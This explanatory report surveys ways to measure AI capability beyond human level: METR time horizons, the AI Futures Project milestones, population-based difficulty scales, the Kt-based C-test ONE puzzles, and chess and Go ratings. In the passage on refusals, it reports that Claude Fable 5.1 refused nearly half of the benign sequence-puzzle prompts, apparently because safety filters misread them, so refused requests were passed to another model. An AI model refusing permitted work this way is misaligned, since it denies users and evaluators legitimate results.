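METR also tried tasks that require judgement, and the models did much worse. When the models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The week-long horizon therefore applies to work like METR's software tasks, which a program can grade. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

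Timing people on longer tasks soon becomes impractical. Assigning three experts to each of 20 month-long tasks would take five person-years of work. With 20 year-long tasks, it would take 60 person-years, and the results would not be ready for at least a year. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the longest would grow tenfold in that year.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that replacing the standard curve with other reasonable ones lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the standard curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. A model's measured horizon can even fall when the model gets better at some tasks.

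The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. One untested bias is that METR may have used stronger experts for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert.

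Even a perfectly measured horizon would not show how large an improvement in capability is. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

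### Tasks that no person has finished

Human time is a usable unit only if somebody can finish the task. When none of METR's experts succeed, METR has no successful times to average and has to estimate. An estimate may be good enough for a large but ordinary programming job, but there is nothing to base one on for a problem nobody has solved. The long failure to prove the Riemann hypothesis suggests a minimum human time, but it doesn't show whether people working without AI would have needed another decade or would never have managed it. If they never would have, the task has no length in human hours and can't be placed on METR's curve.

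Very long tasks are hard to measure in human time even if people could finish them. A 40-year career at 2,000 hours a year comes to 80,000 hours, so a longer task needs a team, and evaluators must decide how large and well organised that team should be. There may also be few such tasks. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them at the same time. If Ngo is right that people can split up nearly any project longer than a year, few tasks would count as much longer than a year.

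The scale also cannot distinguish between systems that outperform people on tasks of every length, even if one is much better than another. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, points out that any such system would have an infinite horizon, meaning that no task is long enough to favour a person.

Meeting METR's 50% standard is slightly different from outperforming people, because people fail too. If experts finished 30% of the month-long projects they attempted and a model finished 40%, the model would outperform them, but its 50% horizon would still be less than a month.

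### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by comparing AI with an AI company's staff and, for the more general milestones, with professionals at large. The definitions below combine those in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) with its plainer wording from 2026.

| Milestone | Current definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding |
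| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Roughly, a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Its lead over the company's top human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
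| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | At virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional |

The automated coder has replaced the "superhuman coder" of *AI 2027* as the group's main coding milestone. A superhuman coder had to be as productive as a company would be with 30 times as many coders, all as good as its best one and 30 times as fast. An automated coder only has to match the existing human coders working without AI.

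The group's forecasting model makes the definitions more exact by limiting computing power. Without such limits, a company could make up for a weak system by running vast numbers of copies. An automated coder may use 5% of the company's supply. With 1% of the supply, a superhuman AI researcher must also have the "research taste" of a staff whose members are all as good as the top researcher. Research taste means skill at choosing directions and experiments and at learning from the results.

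In the model, a TED-AI must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. An ASI must do the same jobs at the level shown in the table.

Both "twice the lead" milestones depend on a formula. The model first finds the percentile an AI would occupy among human researchers. It converts that percentile into s, the number of standard deviations above the median on a bell curve. A system becomes a superintelligent AI researcher when:

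s(AI) − s(top human) = 2 × (s(top human) − s(median human))

If the top researcher is one in 740, that person is 3 standard deviations above the median. The AI must be another 6 above that person, or 9 above the median. On a bell curve, about one person in nine quintillion is that far above the median. Around 110 billion people have ever lived, so no real population includes such a person.

### Whether anyone can measure the gap

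The AI Futures Project deals with the missing people by assuming an unlimited supply of researchers, drawn from the same process that produced the company's own, for example from parallel Earths. This makes the percentile meaningful in principle, but no one can observe it.

The group estimates how much more valuable a top researcher's choice of experiments is than a median researcher's. It also uses data on how quickly AI systems have moved through the human range on other measures. Both inputs have some basis in evidence, but the model must extrapolate beyond the ability of the best person. The group calls its translation from research ability to general ability "very rough".

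The required level also depends on how many people are in the comparison. The superintelligent level is about 7 standard deviations above the median if the top researcher is the best of 100 people, and more than 14 if they are the best of a million. To keep the size and training of a profession from affecting the result, the ASI definition imagines that everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained professionally for the task. The "median professional" is the median of that group. This makes the comparison group the same for every task, but nobody could assemble it.

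The meaning of "twice" is also unclear if, as *General capability* argues, AI capability has no scale with equal steps. Suppose a median researcher's experiments are worth 1 unit each and a top researcher's are worth 10. If we measure leads by subtraction, the top researcher is 9 units ahead of the median, and an AI twice as far ahead of the top researcher produces 28. If we measure them by ratio, the top researcher is ahead by a factor of ten, and the AI must be ahead of the top researcher by two factors of ten, at 1,000. The AI Futures Project measures leads in standard deviations, a convention that no experiment could show to be right.

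The bell curve also fails where human ability has a hard limit. No one could multiply two 100-digit numbers in a millionth of a second, however many Earths we sampled. Any computer that can is above the 100th percentile, or infinitely many standard deviations above the mean. It counts as superintelligent at that task, but the formula can't distinguish it from faster computers.

### What it would take to test each scale

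The automated coder would be the easiest of the project's milestones to test. A company could give the same projects to engineers without AI and to AI without engineers, then compare the results. In a similar trial for a superhuman AI researcher, some of the world's best researchers would have to work without AI for months, and judges would have to be able to tell whose research was more valuable. Companies have little reason to run either trial while people and AI working together do better than either alone.

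Evaluators can more easily measure how much AI speeds people up. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus group reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This one-task pilot had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show how much either model improves on having none, but other evaluators could repeat the design with such a group.

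The AI Futures Project now prefers this kind of evidence for predicting the automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite one does. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In a METR researcher's note, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing a single assumption about how horizons grow could move the predicted date from 2028 to 2049.

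A speed-up can also change forecasts quickly. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. But a company's research speed also depends on its computing power and staff, so two companies with the same speed-up may not have equally capable AI.

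Evaluators could test small versions of Ngo's scale, such as one expert for a day or five for a week, if they had a fair sample of cognitive tasks and judges for the ones that a program can't mark. METR already has timed tasks and automatic marking for part of this range, mostly in software. To measure longer horizons instead of estimating them, it would need experts to finish tasks that take months. Larger groups must be organised as well as paid, and a poorly organised team would make the AI look better than it is. A comparison with eight billion people would be impossible, because everyone in the world would have to work on each task for a year, including the people needed to judge the results.

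## Scales based on world population and on bits of difficulty

Nobody can give a test to everyone on Earth, but researchers can try to estimate how many people would pass it. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, use such estimates to define difficulty. If p is the share of the world's population that would solve a task, the task's level is:

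L = −log_B(p)

B is the base of the logarithm. If B is 10, a task that one person in 10 would solve is at level 1, one in 100 at level 2, and one in 1,000 at level 3. An AI system that reliably solves level 3 tasks therefore does something only about eight million people can do.

"World population" here means everyone, including babies and people whose abilities have declined with age. This makes "human level" easier to reach than it would be with a sample of educated adults. If half of all people could read a bus timetable, for example, that task would be at level 0.3, even though nearly every adult who went to school can do it.

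### Eighteen kinds of difficulty

Tasks can be hard for different reasons, so there are 18 scales instead of one. They come from ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method for describing what a question requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) developed the method.

Eleven of the scales measure cognitive abilities: attention, understanding language, expressing ideas, forming new concepts, understanding other minds, logical, quantitative and spatial reasoning, and three aspects of metacognition. Five more measure knowledge of everyday life and of the applied, formal, natural and social sciences. Atypicality measures how unlikely a question is to appear already in textbooks or online, where a model could have memorised it. Volume measures how much work a question involves. Ten simple additions marked as a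 single question are harder to get right than one addition, but they require no more mathematical ability.

Each scale has a written rubric that describes levels 0 to 5+, with three example questions per level. In one classic psychology question, someone moves Sally's marble while she is away, and the test-taker must predict where she will look for it. This question may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had a language model apply the rubrics, so they could rate 16,108 questions on all 18 scales.

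They then gave the questions to 15 language models, plotted each model's success against the level required, and read off an ability for each scale. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four of the scales, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question requires 4. The ratings also predicted success on individual new questions better than methods that didn't use them, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks.

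Because a rubric describes the question rather than who can answer it, the levels don't shift when AI improves. However, the top level, 5+, covers everything from hard to impossible, and far fewer people may reach level 3 on one scale than on another. Romero and colleagues tried to fix this mismatch between scales by finding out how many people succeed at each level.

### From test results to the whole world

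They needed questions that people had already answered, and found them in five public sources, keeping only questions without pictures:

- PISA 2009, a test of 15-year-olds in 57 countries
- TIMSS 2003 and 2011, mathematics and science tests for pupils aged about 9 and 13
- ICAR, an open set of reasoning tests whose takers were mostly students
- UK Biobank, a health study that gave 13 reasoning questions to middle-aged and older people in Britain
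- ReliabilityBench, 401 questions that 189 people in the United States and Britain answered

None of these groups represents the world, so Romero and colleagues had language models adjust the results to the world population. One PISA question gives a formula relating the length of a man's steps to how many he takes per minute, and asks for his walking speed. In the PISA sample, 19% of students got it right. The prompt describes those students, gives the question and the 19% figure, and asks what share of all people alive in 2025 would answer correctly. It includes an instruction to allow for age, health, access to education and how much people forget after school. Romero and colleagues put such questions to five models in 27 different wordings.

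No one knows the true success rate for the whole world, so they tested the method on a smaller extrapolation. They gave each model the success rate of a subgroup, such as the women or the students of one country, and asked for the rate in the full sample, which they already knew. On ICAR, the five models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points for assuming that the full sample did as well as the subgroup. The models' errors were larger on PISA, at 9 to 11 points.

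On TIMSS, the adjusted estimates were off by 12 to 16 points, and the simple assumption was off by 13. The adjustment barely helped the best model and made the estimates worse for others. Predicted and actual success rates had a correlation of about 0.59 in a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but only about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. This is a serious weakness for a scale based on world population, since most people don't live in English-speaking countries.

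The models also gave very different estimates for the world population. On ICAR, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates differed from the test-takers' actual results by 17 points on average, and Grok 3's by 34.

A small error in percentage points can be a large error at the top of the scale. If a model predicts that 1% of people would solve a task and the true figure is 0.1%, it is off by less than one point, but it puts the task at level 2 instead of level 3. An average error of 3 points is therefore almost no evidence of whether the method can tell rare abilities from extremely rare ones, which is what matters for measuring AI above the level of most people.

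### The level of the last person who can do it

To compare the scales, Romero and colleagues calculated a separate base for each. For a given scale, they kept only questions on which no other scale had a higher rating, then measured how quickly the estimated share of people who succeed falls as the rating rises. A base of 10 means that each step up the scale divides the number of people who succeed by ten.

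The right-hand column below gives the level of a task that exactly one of eight billion people can solve. With a base of 10, that level is 9.9, because log₁₀(8,000,000,000) ≈ 9.9.

| Scale | Calibrated base | Level with one solver on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 6.6 |
| Attention | 17 | 8.0 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 12 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 14 |
| Forming concepts | 3.2 | 20 |
| Atypicality | 3.0 | 21 |
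| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 41 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 49 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 99 |

Going up five levels divides the number of solvers by about 33 million on the volume scale, but only by about three on the spatial reasoning scale. Romero and colleagues conclude that the upper levels of the spatial rubric are too easy and need harder questions. Another possible reason is that school tests contain few very hard questions, which left little data for fitting the top of any scale. For understanding other minds, the slope was negative, which would mean that more people could answer the harder questions. Romero and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of examples.

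Whatever the base, we can't use people to check anything above the level in the right-hand column. If nobody can solve a task, p is zero and its level is infinite. A task that one person in a trillion could solve would be at level 12 in base 10, but there are only eight billion people, so it would probably look the same as a task that no human could ever solve.

In practice, even a very large study can measure difficulty only up to about level 5, where one person in 100,000 can solve a question. About 97,000 people took part in the original ICAR study, and a sample of that size will probably contain one such person or none. The levels from 5 to 9.9 therefore depend on a language model's estimates about people whom nobody has tested.

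Someone could extend the rubrics by describing levels 6, 7 and 8 for logical reasoning without knowing anyone who can solve such problems. But they could no longer use the number of people who succeed to check whether the steps between levels were the right size.

### Difficulty without test-takers

Theoretical computer science offers a way to define difficulty that involves no people at all. It starts from Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how much information it takes to describe something. For a string of symbols x, it is:

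K(x) = min{ℓ(p) : U(p) = x}

Here U is a general-purpose computer, p is a program and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because they have no pattern that would allow a much shorter program. Changing the computer changes K by at most a constant, though the constant can be large. No general method can calculate K. Finding a 500-bit program that prints x proves that K(x) is at most 500, but a shorter program may exist.

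K also ignores how long the program takes to run. The computer scientist Leonid Levin's version, Kt, adds the logarithm of the number of steps, τ(p):

Kt(x) = min{ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p)}

For example, suppose two programs print the same list of numbers. One is 30 bits long but takes about a billion steps (2³⁰), so it scores 30 + 30 = 60. The other is 40 bits long and takes 1,024 steps (2¹⁰), so it scores 40 + 10 = 50. If no other program that prints the list is shorter than 30 bits or scores below 50, K is 30 and Kt is 50.

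Levin described a search that runs all possible programs side by side and gives more time to shorter ones. It finds a given program within about 2^ℓ(p) × τ(p) steps. Kt is the base-2 logarithm of that number, so each extra bit of Kt doubles the number of steps. At a billion steps per second, finding the 40-bit program would take up to 13 days, and finding the 30-bit one up to 37 years.

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used Kolmogorov complexity to define the intelligence of an agent π:

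Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ, meaning every task or world that a program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a K(μ) of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. By this definition, an agent is intelligent if it does well across many environments, particularly simple ones.

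The formula doesn't refer to a human level, so it works the same way above that level as below it. But nobody can calculate the score, because it depends on K and on an infinite number of environments. The choice of computer also affects the score far more than it affects K. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that changing the computer can completely change which agents count as intelligent.

### How C-test ONE makes and checks its questions

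*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) turns Kt into a test that language models can take, C-test ONE, which consists of sequences to continue, like those in IQ tests. It is the successor to a 1998 test by Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado that measured complexity on a very simple computer, where even the days of the week would need a long program.

C-test ONE uses a language model as the computer and ordinary English as the programming language. The length of an instruction depends on how predictable its words are to the model. A word that the model gives a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. Common phrases therefore add fewer bits than odd combinations of words. The number of steps is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model writes while working out the answer.

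The procedure has five stages.

1. Generation. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash writes a rule on a given theme, along with the sequence that it produces. One rule alternates between Michelin star levels, the basic tastes and the days of the week, which gives "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday" and so on.

2. Validation. The same model follows the rule again several times without seeing the earlier result. Hernández-Orallo keeps the sequence only if it comes out the same. Of 151 sequences, 107 passed.

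3. The "unquestionable" filter. A sequence may have more than one sensible continuation. After a, b, b, c, c, the next letter is c if each letter appears once more than the one before, but d if every letter after a appears twice. Gemini writes rival rules that fit the terms shown and then diverge. If a rival costs little more than the intended rule, the examinee must see more terms. The margin is 20.6 bits, the cost of the cheapest way of adding an exception, so "the same rule, except for the next term" isn't a serious rival. This left 71 sequences.

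4. Certification. Qwen3-14B, a small model with 14 billion parameters, sees the start of the sequence and a hint, and must produce up to 20 further terms. The difficulty is the cost of the cheapest hint that works plus the logarithm of the tokens used. Qwen3-14B certified 51 sequences.

5. Scoring. Each examinee sees the start of the sequence, without the hint, and must give the next five terms. All five must be right. Each model gets three attempts, and its ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate is 50%.

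The Michelin sequence shows how certification works. Its first 13 terms include only four tastes. Without a hint, Qwen3-14B continued with "sweet" where the fifth taste, umami, should have come. It made the same mistake with the hint "basic tastes" but answered correctly with "5 basic tastes". That hint counts for 31.6 bits, and the 1,184 tokens Qwen3-14B used add 10.2 bits, so the difficulty is 41.8 bits. The examinees answered correctly in 14 of 36 attempts, and many of them also went back to "sweet".

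A much harder sequence pairs the colours of snooker balls with numbers. Its fourth term is "brown 71". The number comes from multiplying 4 by the brown ball's value of 4, squaring the result to get 256, adding the digits to get 13, adding 4 to get 17, and reversing the digits. Even results are also halved. None of the examinees found the rule. Qwen3-14B didn't find it either, but it could follow the rule when given the full description. That description takes 290 bits, and the total difficulty is 303 bits.

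This is how a weak model can help set questions that are too hard for much stronger ones: it starts with the answer.

### Results from twelve models

Hernández-Orallo tested twelve models, ranging from OLMo-2-7B and the tiny Qwen2.5-1.5B to Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6-sol, which did best. Success fell steadily as difficulty, measured in bits, rose.

| Difficulty in bits | Sequences | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest |
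|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.87 to −0.67. For the ten of the twelve models listed in the Epoch Capabilities Index, ability in bits had a rank correlation of +0.76 with index score. This is a strong result for a test whose difficulties don't depend on how any examinee did. An item response model, by contrast, can't estimate a question's difficulty until some systems have solved it and others have failed.

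The test could also distinguish between models stronger than any of the twelve. GPT-5.6-sol's fitted success rate falls to one third at 190 bits, and the hardest sequence is at 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls the range between these two difficulties a "supra-intelligence window".

### Whether the top of the scale can be trusted

The window from 190 to 380 bits contains ten sequences, and only one of them is above 303 bits. GPT-5.6-sol solved two of the ten on most of its attempts. With so few sequences, its true success rate could be anywhere from 3% to 56%, so Hernández-Orallo can't rule out a rate above one third.

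The window also depends on the model that certifies the sequences. Of three models, only Qwen3-14B certified any of the ten. With Phi-4-reasoning, which also has 14 billion parameters, GPT-5.6-sol's window shrinks to between 178 and 187 bits. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, the window disappears because even the hardest sequence that model can certify is too easy.

The reported difficulties are upper bounds, because a hint with fewer bits may exist that nobody tried. One sequence spells the months backwards and keeps three letters of each. Qwen3-14B certified it at 39.5 bits with the hint "Month names reversed". The hint "Months spelled backwards" takes 37.2 bits and would probably have worked, but it was not tried. That error is small, but others are large. Two of the ten hardest sequences have long descriptions mainly because they spell out lists, such as the chess pieces and the colours of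 the rainbow. The six strongest models solved those two in 61% and 78% of attempts, and a longer search by Hernández-Orallo has since lowered their difficulties.

A problem can also be nearly impossible despite a low score in bits. "The first byte of a standard hash of each number" is a short rule that a computer can follow quickly, but its results look random, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the rule from them. The test contains no such sequences because its certifier, Qwen3-14B, has no program for computing hashes and can't compute them without one. A stronger certifier with access to a computer would allow them to be included.

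The logarithm of the tokens, which distinguishes Kt from Kolmogorov complexity, has barely been tested. Removing it only changes the correlation with success from −0.79 to −0.78. Even the number of characters in Gemini's original rule has a correlation of −0.68. For the six strongest models on the harder half of the sequences, the correlation between Kt and success is only −0.48. The number of characters has a weaker correlation there, −0.31, so the theory seems to add some predictive value beyond the length of the rule.

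Refusals complicate the comparison between models. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of its 213 attempts at the 71 unquestionable sequences, possibly because its safety filters flagged cryptic text as an attempt to get around them. Hernández-Orallo therefore used a version that passes refused requests to another model. That model gave about two fifths of the answers, so the score listed for Fable 5.1 partly reflects the other model's performance. The Claude models without this fallback refused at least once on eight of the ten hardest sequences, where answers matter most. However, leaving out the missing answers instead of counting them as failures doesn't change the overall correlation.

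A larger problem for measuring AI above the human level is that no people took the test, so nobody knows where a good human puzzle-solver would be on the scale. The window starts above the strongest of twelve models, which did not include GPT-6 Astra. More sequences, more certifying models and a human baseline would be fairly cheap to add, since the whole project ran on a single modest graphics processor plus paid access to commercial models.

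The restriction to sequences is harder to remove. Finding the rule behind data is an important part of science, and Hernández-Orallo argues that the method should extend to any problem that involves inferring causes from results. He suggests small games as a next step. But a model could become very good at finding six-step rules about snooker balls without getting better at running a company or judging a research plan. The agreement with Epoch's index is some evidence that the ability is more general, at least among current models. That agreement may not last if developers train on such puzzles, which are easy to generate and mark in large numbers.

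### Whether distances on a scale mean anything

Romero and colleagues, like Hernández-Orallo, aim for a ratio scale, on which it makes sense to say that one value is twice another. Length is a ratio scale because two 2-metre planks laid end to end measure 4 metres.

Levels on the world-population scale also add, but only roughly. If one person in 100 can solve each of two unrelated tasks, one in 10,000 should be able to solve both, which puts the combined task at level 4 (2 + 2). But people who can solve one hard problem are more likely than others to solve the next, so the combined level will be lower. The levels also depend on what people happen to learn. If schools started teaching a skill and the share of people who had it rose from one in 1,000 to one in 10, tasks that need it would drop from level 3 to level 1, even though the tasks hadn't changed.

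Bits add up better, since describing two unrelated rules together takes about as many bits as the two separate descriptions combined. Hernández-Orallo also checked whether changing the certifying model only changes the unit, as switching from metres to feet does. The examinees' abilities under Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, with no sign that the zero point had shifted. This supports the idea that only the unit changes, but the test used just three small language models, and the difficulty of individual sequences varied much more between them. The reversed months had a difficulty of 50 bits under Qwen3-14B, 114 under Qwen3-8B and 128 under Phi-4-reasoning.

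Even so, a ratio of bits isn't obviously a ratio of intelligence. Gemini 3.8 Flash has an ability of 143 bits and Gemini 3.6 Flash has 140. The newer model is 2% better measured in bits, but eight times better measured in steps of Levin's search, because 2³ = 8. Both figures are correct, but the models don't search that way, since no computer could run anywhere near 2¹⁴⁰ steps.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds the same ambiguity in chess. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, but Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. The same progress is therefore exponential when measured in odds. Ord sees no agreement on which measure is more natural, or on whether there is a right answer. Progress can speed up on one reasonable scale while slowing down on another.

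Some conclusions don't depend on the choice of scale. If one system is ahead of another in Elo, it is also ahead in odds. And if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm, so Ord can still ask whether AI progress could in theory become infinite in a finite time.

It is safest to read each distance in its own unit. A distance on the population scale is a claim about how many people could do a task, such as a tenth as many, and a large enough study could check it, at least at the lower levels. A distance in bits is a claim about computation, such as that a search would take eight times as long.

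An infinite value on a scale also needs careful interpretation. Suppose one system fails once in 100 tasks, a later one fails once in 1,000, and a third never fails. Their success rates rise only slightly, from 99% to 99.9% to 100%, but the average number of tasks between failures rises from 100 to 1,000 to infinity. Ord points out that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the second measure, so an infinite horizon would just mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR uses.

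## Chess and Go programs rated by playing one another

Chess and Go provide the longest record of measuring AI above the human level. The rules determine who wins, so nobody has to understand a program's moves to grade it.

Chess programs overtook the best players gradually. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by only 3.5 points to 2.5, and leading players remained competitive for several years afterwards. Vladimir Kramnik drew an eight-game match with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew matches with Deep Junior and X3D Fritz in 2003. In 2005 Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's ten best players, by 5.5 to 0.5. In 2006 a newer Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, the world champion, by 4 to 2. Few leading players have played a top program on equal terms since.

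### The gap in ratings

The evidence for the programs' lead now comes mainly from their games against each other. CCRL (2026), a group of volunteer testers, rates 2,782 programs from nearly two million games. Stockfish 17.1 leads its blitz list of May 2026 with 3,792 points. The highest official rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in May 2014. If both numbers belonged to one scale, the gap would be 910 points, and the Elo formula would give Carlsen at his peak an expected score of:

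1 / (1 + 10^(910/400)) ≈ 0.0053

That is half a point in about 95 games, so he would draw one and lose the other 94.

But Stockfish's rating comes from games against other programs and Carlsen's from games against people, and the two groups have played each other too little recently to show how ratings on one list compare with ratings on the other. CCRL's ten-point margin of error for Stockfish covers only luck in games between programs. The programs also get the equivalent of two minutes each, plus one second per move, on a 2013 processor, while Carlsen's games lasted hours.

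A program's rating can differ by hundreds of points between lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (25th July)* gives the newer Stockfish 18 a rating of 3,827 on a list that uses partly shuffled starting positions. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)* (2025) gives Stockfish 17.1 a rating of 4,081 at Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns more thoroughly. With a rating of 4,081, the formula predicts that Carlsen would draw about one game in 500 instead of one in 95.

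Draws make ratings at the top harder to interpret. Chess is probably a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake, so even a perfect player couldn't beat an opponent that never makes one. Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* reports 27,000 games between Stockfish 18 and other strong programs. Stockfish won 8,829, lost 1,398 and drew the remaining 62%. Its score of 63.8% corresponds to a lead of 98 rating points over its opponents. Leaving out the draws would raise its score to 86% and its lead to about 320 points.

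A match between AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 had a similar result. Lystad's *GM Andrew Tang vs Leela Chess Zero* gives the score as 28 wins for AlphaZero, 72 draws and no losses. That score corresponds to a lead of only 100 Elo points.

Draws may also make the forecast for Carlsen too pessimistic. A grandmaster who played only for a draw might get one more often than once in 95 games, but nobody has played enough of these games to test the formula across such a wide rating gap.

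### Unbalanced starting positions

Testers can reduce draws by starting games from positions where one side is already at a clear disadvantage. Stockfish's developers use openings that give White roughly a 50% chance of winning when two equal programs play. The programs play each opening twice, swapping colours, so neither benefits from getting the better side. If each program wins with White, or both games are drawn, the score is 1–1. A program that wins with White and draws with Black wins the pair 1.5–0.5.

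Starting games from unbalanced openings can separate programs that would draw nearly every game from the normal starting position. It also enlarges the rating differences between them, so testers can't mix these ratings with those from balanced openings. Because no people take part, the ratings don't help locate the human level.

### Giving grandmasters extra pieces

Handicap games directly measure a program's margin over people. The stronger side starts with fewer pieces, and testers increase the handicap until the scores are about even. Even scores are more informative than lopsided ones, because it is hard to tell from 94 losses and one draw how much stronger the winner is.

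The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns by playing itself, have built versions for odds games, in which a player starts without one or more pieces. Chess players usually count a knight as worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. The project's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports a match at knight odds, and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports one at rook odds. The project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public challenge in which Leela played without its queen against opponents who gave up only a knight.

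| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time for each player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds per move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura | blitz | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Queen for knight | International master Felix Xie | 3 minutes, plus 1 second per move | won 32–25 |
| Queen for knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second per move | lost 14–20 |

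The queen-for-knight challenge offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. Only Xiong, whose official blitz rating is above 2,700, did so, though he had a losing record on his first day. At the challenge's speed, Leela performed like a player with an official blitz rating of about 2,580. It did more than 100 points better when the players had no extra second per move, though part of the difference may be that they had less practice then.

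So the margin depends heavily on how long people have to think. Two knights are only a slightly larger handicap than queen for knight. But in five two-knight games at Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Leela won one, drew three and lost one, performing like a club player rated 1,743. Three of the games were against 12- and 13-year-olds whose ratings probably lagged behind their ability. The organisers think Leela would break even against established adults rated about 2,000, still far below grandmaster level.

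Odds games also reward a skill that ordinary ratings don't measure. A program that starts a knight down should lose whatever it plays if its opponent replies perfectly, so it needs to predict which moves a person will find hardest to answer. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that finding the best moves matters much less here than keeping up the tension, even if that means giving up more pawns. Specialised training seems to help a lot. An earlier program, Komodo Dragon, won only 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters.

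### Giving professionals extra stones

In Go, the weaker player may start with extra stones on the board, so handicap stones can serve as the same unit for measuring programs below and above the human level. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, programs before AlphaGo had beaten professionals of the highest rank, 9 dan, when given four or five stones. The Korea Times (2021) reports that in 2019 Lee Sedol won one game and lost one against the Korean program HanDol when given two stones, and lost a game without a handicap.

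In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, 2–1 after receiving two stones in each game. Two stones are worth about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says the organisers chose these conditions to make the chances roughly equal.

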